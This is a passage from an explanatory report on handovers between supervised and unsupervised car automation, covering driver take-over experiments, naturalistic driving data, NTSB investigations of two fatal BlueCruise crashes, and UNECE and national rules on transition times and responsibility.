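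|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode | None | 30 | 8 |
| Unsupervised mode | Take-over request 9 or 18 s before the object | 33 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control, with the driver steering | None | 15 | 0 |

Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the first two groups, although they took part in separate experiments. Only 6 of the 17 drivers given nine seconds' notice had seen the object before the vehicle ahead moved aside, yet all 17 said they had understood that they needed to act. They had seen less of the danger than many of the supervising drivers, but they knew that avoiding it was their responsibility. The drivers using adaptive cruise control were already steering, so they had no reason to expect the car to steer around the object.

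Handing over control completely also has risks. Three of the 16 drivers with 18 seconds' notice took ten seconds or more to switch off the automation. Two failed at their first attempt, and the third had her feet up on the seat and two things in her hands. With nine seconds' notice, all three would probably have been too late. A monitoring request would not have required them to find the right buttons, but like the supervising drivers, they would have been watching a car that was still steering.

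Even drivers who know that the car won't help may respond later when they are supervising. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people travel through a simulated town, both driving manually and supervising with their hands off the wheel. The researchers told them that the automation could not detect any hazard. When driving, most reacted to a possible hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, before it became a real one, but when supervising they tended to wait until it had. Misplaced trust is a less likely explanation here than in Gothenburg. However, the researchers also told the drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking switched it off, so they had a reason to wait.

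The length of the supervised stretch may matter too. Lu and colleagues asked drivers to monitor a single crossing, where they could see what to watch for. A car that starts to need supervision when a traffic jam clears may need it for half an hour with no particular hazard in view, which is closer to the Gothenburg experiment. Lu and colleagues also warn that if a request comes too early, drivers' attention may lapse before it is needed. In seven of the 68 cases they recorded, drivers had gone back to their game within seven seconds.

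### Returning the steering gradually

A monitoring request changes what the driver looks at but leaves the steering with the car. Another approach is for the driver and the car to share the steering for a while. In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the middle of the lane while the driver also holds it. The driver can feel the motor's force, and the system detects the driver's. As the motor's force fades, the driver does more of the steering. Pipkorn suggests something similar for drivers who stop supervising properly. The car could first require them to rest their hands on the wheel, then to resist its steering, and finally to steer.

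Sharing the steering might correct the misunderstanding that led to the crashes in Gothenburg, because a driver who has to steer to stay in the lane can feel that the car is no longer doing everything. But it might reinforce the misunderstanding if the assistance is so good that the driver barely notices having to steer.

*Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) tested this kind of assistance in driving simulators at the University of Leeds, in transitions without immediate danger. The results depended on who started the transition. When the car started it, drivers were slow to engage with the steering and their gaze wandered. Strong assistance helped them most in the first five seconds. When drivers started it themselves, they were already committed to steering. The assistance didn't help them, and it sometimes worked against them and made the drive less comfortable.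 The same driver might therefore need firm support after a take-over request but none after pressing a button to resume driving.

Maggi also tried intermittent assistance, so that drivers would feel brief conflicts with the wheel. This may have prompted them to engage sooner when the car had started the transition, but it had no particular benefit when the drivers had started it themselves.

Lane-keeping assistance did not help drivers decide what to do about other traffic. They could manage a lane change well only about ten seconds after the transition began, regardless of who had started it. A car that shares the steering for five seconds could therefore return control smoothly to a driver who is not yet ready to move around a stopped vehicle.

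## What do real traffic and crash investigations show?

In most of the experiments described so far, a researcher decided when the mode would change and what danger would follow. On everyday trips, drivers usually decide when to switch the automation on and off, and most changes lead to nothing dangerous. Recordings of such trips show ordinary mode changes, and investigators have reconstructed a few trips that ended in crashes.

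### Everyday changes between manual and assisted driving

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents recordings from volunteers' own cars. A device on the windscreen filmed the road and the driver, and logged signals such as steering, pedal use and which assistance was on. The recordings cover 205 hours of driving by 173 people in 108 car models. The analysis uses 162 of those hours, in which 150 drivers switched from manual to assisted driving 1,800 times and back 1,793 times. Some form of assistance was on for about 89 hours, so drivers returned to manual driving roughly once for every three minutes of assisted driving.

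Drivers started most of these returns themselves. In 92.5% of them, the driver had braked, accelerated or steered in the three seconds before the assistance went off. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to the car. This division is approximate because it wrongly attributes a return to the car if the driver only pressed a cancel button, and to the driver if they happened to steer just before the car switched the assistance off. Even so, everyday driving clearly differs from a typical take-over experiment, in which the car requests a take-over and the driver responds.

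The car was steering or controlling its speed, but not both, for about 16% of the driving time. Drivers therefore often have to know which of the two they must do themselves, even on uneventful trips.

These figures may not apply to drivers in general. 96% of the transitions came from one setup, in which openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars, did the steering and the car's own adaptive cruise control handled the speed. Five drivers contributed 31% of the hours, and 80 contributed less than half an hour each. People who install such software and share their recordings probably know more about automation than most owners. The recordings also cover only supervised driving, so none of the drivers were taking over from a mode that allowed them to look away.

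### Predicting that a driver is about to take over

If a car could tell that its driver was about to intervene, it could prepare to return control smoothly. Wang and colleagues tested how well models could use five seconds of data to predict whether the mode would change in the next three seconds. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, and a perfect model would score 1.

| What the model had to predict | Score from guessing | Best score |
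|---|---|---|
| The driver will switch assistance on | 0.148 | 0.335 |
| Assistance will go off, with the driver's steering and pedal inputs included | 0.120 | 0.514 |
| Assistance will go off, using only data from before the driver began to act | 0.035 | 0.070 |

The models did best when they could detect a take-over that had already begun. For the last task, the researchers removed the steering and pedal inputs and ended the data at least one second before the driver's first action. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing. Giving the models up to a minute of earlier data did not help much.

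Even the better scores are too low for practical use. With a limit of one false alarm per hour, the best model detected 28% of take-overs when it had the driver's inputs, and at most 2% when it had to predict the take-overs.

The test of predicting take-overs in advance included only 92 of them, but a second set of 160 gave similar results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings lack the information needed for prediction, and suggest that more detailed measurements of gaze or physiology might provide it. Some drivers may also show no outward sign of deciding to take over until they move.

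### The seconds after a take-over

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied a larger set of 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers. These also came from supervised modes, but about two-thirds involved factory-fitted systems. The researchers reviewed the recordings and kept 6,206 take-overs in which the driver stayed in the lane or continued to follow another car, excluding those where the driver had taken over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

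In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the assistance switched off. Take-over time has no clear meaning in these cases because there was no request to measure it from.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if both kept their current speeds. In 78.5% of the cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

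Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until they have braked hard enough, so this result does not mean that taking over made the situation worse. Nobody knows what the car would have done if they had not taken over. But the result does show why a driver's first touch of the brake is a poor measure of when the danger has passed.

The recordings also suggest that drivers sometimes intervene because the car isn't braking as they would. Wang and Zhou modelled how drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the preceding seconds of assisted driving. They focused on looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. A car closing at 5 metres per second has a looming value of 0.1 per second at 50 metres and 0.2 at 25 metres. The assistance was more likely to switch off when looming rose further than the modelled driver would have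 allowed. This fits Pipkorn and colleagues' explanation of the test-track crashes, which was also based on looming.

### Eight driving assessors in traffic jams

Neither collection includes an unsupervised mode. Wang and Zhou's comparison of the main datasets lists one source on automated driving from European pilot projects, L3Pilot, which provides processed indicators rather than recordings of individual take-overs. None of the datasets they list would show how often the owner of a production car responds late to a take-over request, or not at all. US crash reports cover unsupervised modes, but they leave out every take-over that went well.

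In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) report a Dutch experiment on how people behave in such a mode in real traffic. They recruited senior assessors from the Dutch driving-test authority, who train new examiners. Each sat in the back of a Wizard-of-Oz car with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, watching the road ahead on a screen, while a professional drove from the front. In traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h, the assessors could switch on a simulated unsupervised mode. The researchers told them they did not have to watch the road while it was on and asked them to say what they were thinking.

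The eight assessors whose recordings were usable spent an average of 73 minutes in this part of the experiment. Together they received 88 take-over requests, 34 of them urgent, and took over another 43 times without a request, often because the car was leaving a large gap or holding up traffic. They generally kept watching the road and the mirrors, and one said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." There were a few exceptions, such as one man who briefly checked his phone.

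When a request came, the assessors looked for its cause as well as for other vehicles. If they could see no reason for it, they wondered what they had missed. One assessor noticed a motorcyclist and guessed that the car might have reacted to the rider. Looking for a cause could help a driver find a hazard, but it could also take up time if a dirty sensor had triggered the request.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues say that this behaviour blurs the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3. It does so only for what these drivers did, since the mode still gave them permission to look away. Several features of the experiment also encouraged them to keep watching:

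- The simulated automation could not follow a route, so the assessors had to take over before each motorway exit.
- Requests came about once every seven minutes, which may have made it easier to stay attentive than to keep returning from another activity.
- Commenting aloud on the traffic requires a person to look at it.
- The assessors knew that they were in a Wizard-of-Oz car, and their job is to watch for mistakes.

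One of the assessors attributed his alertness to professional habit, and another thought that ordinary drivers would check the mirrors less often. Some experimenters also let situations such as a widening gap develop further than others did, which led to more unprompted take-overs.

The study shows that skilled people can keep supervising while using an unsupervised mode, and it gives examiners a standard to consider. But eight assessors are too few to show how common this is. Even if three in ten assessors would normally stop watching, a random group of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time. Ordinary owners could differ much more, especially after months of use. In Large and colleagues' five-day commuting experiment, drivers watched the road less as the week went on. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite a similar change among new users of a supervised mode, who reported doing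 more unrelated activities as they gained experience.

### The Autopilot recall

Official investigations have focused on supervised modes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change how Autopilot keeps drivers engaged. One concern was that drivers might not notice when the car had cancelled its steering assistance, and would then be driving manually without knowing it, as some of the Tesla drivers in Wilson's study were.

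A recall identifies a risk, but does not show how many crashes, if any, began with a driver not noticing a cancellation. To find out, investigators need a record of when the mode changed and what the driver did next.

### Two crashes in a hands-free mode

Such records cover part of the time before two fatal crashes in 2024. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's supervised driving system, hit a stationary vehicle at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but does not regulate cars, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

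BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and, on approved motorways, a hands-free mode. The driver must watch the road in both. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, and the car gives an alert if the driver looks away for five seconds straight. On the evening of 24 February, a Mach-E in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in roadworks in Philadelphia and killed two people, one of whom had stopped to help the other.

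| Time before impact | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | – | BlueCruise available but not on; driver looking away |
| 1 min 43 s | – | Hands-required mode; driver looking at the road |
| 1 min 26 s | – | Hands-free mode |
| 29 s | Alert to look at the road | – |
| 26 s | – | Alert to look at the road |
| 23 s | – | Driver looking at the road |
| 8 s | Second alert | – |
| Last 5 s | Driver looking mostly at the central screen | Driver facing the windscreen, apparently holding a phone |
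| Impact | Hands-free mode, 74.7 mph | Hands-free mode, 72.4 mph |

Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid the collisions. In Philadelphia, the last recorded mode change came almost a minute and a half before the crash, so the driver had time to adjust. The San Antonio car had also changed modes several times, but the NTSB does not give the time of the last change. A separate record, which ended five and a half minutes before that crash, includes two changes from hands-free to hands-required driving. Each came with a visual alert, and the driver put his hands on the wheel within two seconds, but he still failed to supervise the car later.

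Both cars classified their drivers as attentive during the last five seconds. In San Antonio, this happened because even a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. The San Antonio driver had been following directions to a charging station. The NTSB states in one passage that he looked at the road for a total of no more than 0.4 seconds during the last five seconds, and in another that he looked for about one second.

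In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout. But an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her, and the system could not distinguish looking at a phone held there from looking at the road. The eye-tracking studies described earlier had the same weakness.

The display would not have shown either driver everything they needed to know about the automation. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because the system may not be able to distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual does not mention this 65 mph threshold. Automatic emergency braking could in principle still have responded, but the Philadelphia car's sensors detected the stopped vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and with too little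 confidence for the system to brake.

### Causes, inferences and allegations

The recordings show the speeds, the modes and the absence of braking, but what the drivers were thinking must be inferred. The NTSB concluded that both had relied too much on the automation, based partly on the alerts they had already received for looking away. It named distraction as part of the probable cause of both crashes. For the Philadelphia crash, it also named alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and estimated the driver's blood alcohol at about twice the legal limit or slightly above.

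Overreliance is plausible, but it doesn't explain everything. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, and she was already looking away at 77 mph before she switched BlueCruise on. She told police the car was in "auto drive" mode, which might mean she misunderstood her role, or might just be her name for the feature. The NTSB could not interview her or examine her phone. It listed her speed, about 27 mph above the limit, as a contributing factor, along with Ford's decision to let the automation drive that fast through roadworks. In the San Antonio crash, it listed the car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to the Honda driver's drunkenness.

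According to Newsday, prosecutors later charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still awaiting a trial date in March 2026. The charge is an allegation, and the NTSB's conclusions do not establish whether the driver is guilty. KTVZ reports that Ford told CNN the NTSB had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the system. Shepardson reports that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending when the NTSB announced its findings, though an open investigation does not establish a defect.

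### Why crash files and experiments give different pictures

Crash files cover only trips that ended in a crash. If one mode change in a million led to a crash, ten million changes would leave investigators with ten files and no record of the 9,999,990 changes that went well. Someone who read only those files would think failure was normal. Investigators also know how each trip ended, so a glance at the navigation screen looks like a cause, although many drivers glance at the screen and arrive safely.

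US reporting rules can add to this impression. Manufacturers must report certain serious crashes if a supervised mode was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reports therefore include crashes that happen just after a driver has taken over, but also some in which the automation played no part.

Some crashes are also missing from the files. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents with supervised modes, about 85% of the national total, and Ford reported 35. The NTSB suspects that much of this difference comes from how makers find out about crashes, since most of Tesla's reports began with data the car sent automatically. Crash files can therefore undercount crashes even while exaggerating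 how often a trip goes wrong. Nor can the totals be used to rank makers by safety.

Comparing crash rates avoids part of the problem. The NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared BMW and Nissan cars that had a supervised mode with the same or similar models that had only features such as collision warnings and automatic braking. The supervised mode did not lower crash rates, but the study does not show that it raised them either. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019.

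Experiments are more likely to overstate how well drivers perform than to understate it. Participants are normally sober and rested, have just heard the rules, know that someone is watching and expect something to happen. Researchers could not ethically have a drunk person with a phone drive at 72 mph at three in the morning.

In one respect, though, experiments make driving look more dangerous than it is, because they confront everyone with a hazard. When 28% of the supervising drivers near Gothenburg hit an object in their lane, this measured how often drivers fail once the car has already failed. The crash rate on the road also depends on how often the car fails:

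crashes per hour = hazards per hour that the car misses × share of those hazards that the driver also misses

For illustration, if a car missed one serious hazard every 10,000 hours and its driver missed 28% of those, the car would crash about once every 36,000 hours. Experiments can estimate the percentage that drivers miss, at least for sober people who are paying some attention. Estimating how often the car misses a hazard requires recordings of ordinary driving that also include the hazards drivers dealt with in time.

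## What do the rules require during a transition?

Regulators had to write rules for unsupervised modes before they had recordings of how owners use them. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before selling a new model, and many of the technical requirements come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers unsupervised modes that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers supervised modes. The United Nations lists more than 50 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States.

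The 2023 version of Regulation 157 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. UNECE has since adopted four supplements on matters such as lane changes and electromagnetic interference. The summaries in *UN R157* (2022), a page on the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, don't mention any change to the transition times.

### Before the request

The driver must deliberately switch on the unsupervised mode. It may activate only if the driver is belted in the seat and available to take over, the automation passes a self-check, the data recorder works, and the conditions are suitable. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre. If any condition for activation is no longer met, the car must normally issue a take-over request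 immediately.

A driver can be "available" without watching the road, even while absorbed in an email. The car must have detected at least two signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls in the last 30 seconds. If it can't detect two, it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a take-over request. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

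Together, these limits allow a car to drive for 55 seconds or more with nobody ready to take over. If a driver falls asleep just after showing two signs of being available, the car may take up to 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable and warn for up to 15 more before it issues a request. It must then normally wait at least another ten seconds before it starts to stop. The regulation can allow this delay because the car must do the whole driving task in the meantime.

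### From the request to a stop

UNECE sets these times for a driver who does not respond:

| Time after the take-over request begins | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both; stop films and other non-driving activities on its own screens; show a picture of hands on a steering wheel |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the request more insistent and, if moving, add a vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
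| 10 s at the earliest | Start the minimal risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights |

The car keeps driving for the first ten seconds after the request. It may slow down but should not stop unless the situation requires it. During the minimal risk manoeuvre it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². A car that held its speed for ten seconds and then braked at that rate would stop about 14 seconds after the request if it was travelling at 60 km/h, and about 19 seconds after the request if it was travelling at 130 km/h. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping. After the stop, the mode stays unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

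After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting the ten-second minimum.

How far ahead the car issues the request depends on whether the event is planned. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds. With the same assumptions about speed and braking, that is at least 200 metres ahead at 60 km/h and 520 metres ahead at 130 km/h. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the car issues the request when it detects the event, however close it is.

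The sensors may not detect obstacles far enough ahead to give the driver ten seconds' warning. The minimum forward detection range is 46 metres for a mode that works up to 60 km/h and 150 metres for one that works up to 130 km/h. At those speeds, the car would cover these distances in 2.8 and 4.2 seconds. It must therefore be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver to respond in time.

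### What counts as taking over

The driver can end the unsupervised mode in three main ways:

- **Using the off switch.** The design must prevent accidental presses and ensure that the driver controls the steering, for example by placing the switch on the steering wheel.
- **Steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.** The input has to override the automation, so a light touch is not enough.
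- **Taking hold of the wheel after a request.** This counts only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive.

Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel only triggers a take-over request, as the driver of the BMW in the TNO tests discovered.

The car can confirm that the driver is attentive by checking that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. The regulation sets no minimum time for this. It also doesn't explicitly require the check when the driver uses the off switch, so a driver could press a button on the wheel and become responsible without looking up. Drivers did this in about 5% of the take-overs in Pipkorn's road study.

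While the mode is on, the car must show a dedicated symbol and a second indication that the driver can notice in peripheral vision. When the mode ends, the car may show this by removing the symbol. It must also sound a signal, unless the driver took over after a request that already included one. A driver who takes over after such a request may therefore have only the missing symbol to confirm that the car is no longer steering.

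UNECE also prohibits the car from moving automatically from this mode into one that continuously steers or controls speed. So the car in the earlier example could not switch itself to its supervised mode when traffic exceeded 60 km/h. The only exception is that the car may reduce its steering support gradually, to help the driver get used to steering again. The regulation does not specify whether preselecting supervised assistance, as a driver can in the S-Class, counts as choosing the change.

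The rule prevents a driver from becoming a supervisor without noticing, but it also makes the handover more abrupt. A take-over request under Regulation 157 is always a request to drive manually, so the driver goes straight from out of the loop to in the loop. A carmaker could add an earlier prompt to look up, but the car would keep driving until the driver took over.

### Checks on a driver who is supervising

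Regulation 171 treats the driver as responsible throughout, so it limits how long the driver may stop supervising. These limits apply above 10 km/h. The table shows the latest times the original version allows, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Car's response | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s, or 10 s if the driver is watching the road | 5 s |
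| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 s, or 20 s | 8 s |
| Alert to steer without assistance | – | 13 s |
| Start of an automatic stop | 25 s, or 30 s | 18 s |

The first eyes-on request comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. The driver must then look back for as long as the situation requires, and for at least 0.2 seconds. A glance of that length reset the timer in the San Antonio crash, but UNECE also requires makers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look back. If the car starts more than one automatic stop because of the driver's inattention, it must keep the mode off for the rest of the trip.

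A supervised mode can also end because it has reached its limits. The car must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a way the driver can control. If it detects the limit in advance, it must give "appropriate lead time", but the regulation doesn't define this in seconds. A visual signal alone may sometimes be enough, so the rules allow some changes that a driver watching the road might miss.

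To prevent mode confusion, UNECE requires that the interface not cause confusion with the car's other systems, and that the supervised mode's status display be clearly distinguishable from that of any unsupervised mode. Makers must also explain the transitions to owners and must not mislead them about the level of automation. These requirements are sensible, but they set no maximum error rate and do not specify an experiment with ordinary drivers. An approval authority therefore has to judge whether a display is clear enough. TNO's work on human factors in type approval was meant to help with this.

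The rules for supervised modes have since become more permissive. An amended version became binding on 26 September 2025 on the parties that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes its purpose as to allow manoeuvres that the car starts itself and let makers omit requests to hold the wheel. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed a further version, which the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, criticised. The council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that cars could overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways or on the wheel on any road.

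GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records objections within the working party too. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that the changes might bring supervised systems "too close to ADS", meaning automated driving systems that need no supervision. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This explains why the rules changed so often but doesn't answer the question about evidence.

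### Who is responsible

These regulations govern the design of cars. National law determines whether the person in the driver's seat has committed an offence or has to pay for damage, and the UK and Germany differ on who counts as the driver.

| Stage | UK: Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Germany: Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | The person is a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for how the car drives | The person is still the driver but may turn away from the road |
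| During a request | The immunity continues until the person takes control or the transition period ends | The driver must resume control without undue delay |
| After taking control | The person is an ordinary driver | The person drives manually, with the usual duties |

Under the UK Act, a mode counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor the car or its surroundings so that they can intervene immediately. A supervised mode cannot qualify, so its driver never has this immunity. A company, normally the maker or developer, is responsible to the regulator for how a car drives in an authorised unsupervised mode. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A user-in-charge who ignores a take-over request loses the immunity when the transition period ends, even if the car is still driving itself. The government plans to implement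 the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

The UK already applies Regulation 157. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that an automated lane-keeping system performs the driving task instead of the driver when it is active. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles must compensate people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

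In Germany, a person who switches on an unsupervised mode of this kind is still legally the driver. They must stay alert enough to respond to a request to take over. They must resume driving "without undue delay" if the car requests it, or if they recognise, or it is obvious, that the conditions for using the mode no longer apply. A driver may have time to look around first, since the phrase does not mean "instantly", but the law does not specify a number of seconds. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage regardless of fault. The driver is presumed to be at fault but can rebut this, for example by showing that they used the mode properly.

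Both systems depend on knowing exactly when control changed. UNECE requires the car to record when the unsupervised mode starts and ends, when it issues a take-over request, and why. Each recorded time must be accurate to within one second. These records can show who was driving for most of a trip, but they may not settle a dispute about a crash a second after the driver took hold of the wheel.

### The new UN regulation, China and the United States

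A broader UN regulation will cover automated driving systems in general, including Level 3. Delegates approved the global rules on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that automated driving systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and that cars must record safety data.

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the relevant agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, probably as Regulation 185.

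The new regulation has its own requirements for when the automation can't continue. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that the drafters were still changing them shortly before the vote. These requirements could matter more than Regulation 157 for future cars, because a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping mode from Regulation 157 if it has approval under the new regulation. Regulation 157's ten-second minimum would then not apply to that mode.

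China and the United States do not apply Regulation 157, but they helped to write a parallel global technical regulation, which countries adopt through their own legislation. The global regulation relies heavily on evidence from the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after sale, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

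China is preparing a mandatory national standard. Its industry ministry told Xinhua that the standard would add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 and strengthen user training to prevent misuse (*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems*, 2026). The draft was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026, according to Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026).

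The United States supported the global regulation, but no federal safety standard sets a minimum time for a handover. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the federal regulator can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. State laws determine who counts as the driver.

### Time to respond and time to understand

Ten seconds is well above the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds, so most drivers can respond physically in time. But for the slowest drivers in Pipkorn's test-track experiment, a car following Regulation 157 could have begun stopping before they took over.

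Ten seconds is less generous for understanding the traffic, since it falls short of the 12 to 20 seconds that Lu's motorway clips suggest.

The regulation requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but it does not guarantee the driver ten seconds to look around first. A driver who grabs the wheel and looks up after three seconds can end the automated mode at that moment, and the car does not have to keep driving while they work out what is happening.

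Under UNECE rules, a request to take over must leave "sufficient time" for "a safe transition to manual driving". That could include time to understand the scene, but the specific tests concern the driver's hands, inputs, gaze and head movements. Neither the introduction to Regulation 157 nor its rules on transitions explains the choice of four and ten seconds. The British law commissions, whose 2022 report led to the UK Act, explicitly recommended giving the user-in-charge enough time to gain situation awareness.

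In the introduction to Regulation 171, which covers supervised modes, UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". This reasonably explains why hands and eyes are used as substitutes, but the drivers who hit the inflatable car near Gothenburg would have passed an eye check. UNECE also warns that drivers may supervise less as the automation improves, because they come to trust it more.

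The rules leave the most room for error when a driver chooses to switch directly from an unsupervised mode to a supervised one. Regulation 157 prohibits this change only when it is automatic. Regulation 171 requires that the car be able to monitor the driver before the supervised mode switches on, but not that the driver already be watching the road. A driver could press the button while still reading, receive the first eyes-on request five seconds later and, in some cases, satisfy it with a glance lasting a fraction of a second. Neither regulation gives the driver a set period to take in the traffic around the car before becoming responsible for supervising it.

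## Should one car offer both supervised and unsupervised driving?

A carmaker can avoid the change from unsupervised to supervised driving by offering only one of the two modes. That would remove a source of error, but drivers would lose a mode they want, and the remaining one would still have problems.

### Why makers combine the modes

The two modes suit different conditions. In BMW's 7 Series, the supervised mode covered motorway speeds and the unsupervised mode only slow traffic. BMW promoted the pair as a chance to "enjoy the benefits of both systems in the same car". A driver with only the unsupervised mode would have had to drive manually whenever traffic flowed freely, while one with only the supervised mode would have had to supervise the car in every traffic jam.

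Only the unsupervised mode lets drivers do other things while they travel. Sterling Anderson, General Motors' chief product officer, suggests in Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025) that they could catch up on work or watch television. An analyst quoted by St. John and Householder expects people to be more willing to pay for automation once they can take their eyes off the road. Both were discussing what customers want, not safety.

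A supervised mode can also take over when the unsupervised one ends, so that the driver can work out what the traffic is doing without having to steer. Some drivers expect this. In the Gothenburg study by Kim and colleagues, one participant who had used the supervised mode earlier said of it, "I still wanted to be in that one."

The safety case for adding a supervised mode is weaker. The insurance institute's comparison of BMW and Nissan cars did not find lower crash rates in cars with a supervised mode, so the mode's main benefit may be comfort.

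### Why combining them invites errors

The main objection to offering both modes is that they feel alike but require different things of the driver. Kim and colleagues argue that a better display can prevent some errors, but not those caused by the way the modes fit together. A louder sound or a larger icon won't help drivers understand why the car returned to manual driving when they expected supervised driving. Kim and colleagues therefore want carmakers to examine where the design itself departs from what drivers expect.

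Kim and colleagues don't recommend abandoning conditionally automated driving, although their paper's title asks whether it is a bad idea. Their study could not show that combining modes causes errors, because all 16 drivers used a car with both. Feldhütter's experiment provides better evidence. Its drivers made more mode errors when the modes alternated than when they had only the supervised one.

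Phil Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated cars, is concerned with supervised driving itself. His central argument in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* is that people get worse at supervising automation as it gets better. Suppose a car stops correctly at 999 stop signs and then drives through the thousandth. Koopman doubts that any driver would still be ready to brake. A driver who passed ten stop signs a day would have seen more than three months of faultless stops. This hypothetical example fits the results of the test-track experiment near Gothenburg, where more than a quarter of drivers hit an object after half an hour of almost perfect automated driving.

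Drivers may carry trust from the unsupervised mode into the supervised one, because every unsupervised trip gives them more evidence that the car can drive without supervision. This is an inference from Koopman's essay, which does not discuss cars with both modes. Kim and colleagues suspected that some drivers who let go of the wheel had carried over trust in this way. To test for this effect properly, researchers would have to follow owners of cars with both modes for months and compare them with owners whose cars have only a supervised mode.

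Another objection is that a person called back at short notice is a weak fallback. Koopman estimates that a driver who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to regain situation awareness, while an uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash in a few seconds. A supervised mode provides no backup during that delay, but in an unsupervised mode the car has to keep driving while the driver regains awareness, so a slow response is dangerous only if the car can neither keep driving nor stop safely without the driver.

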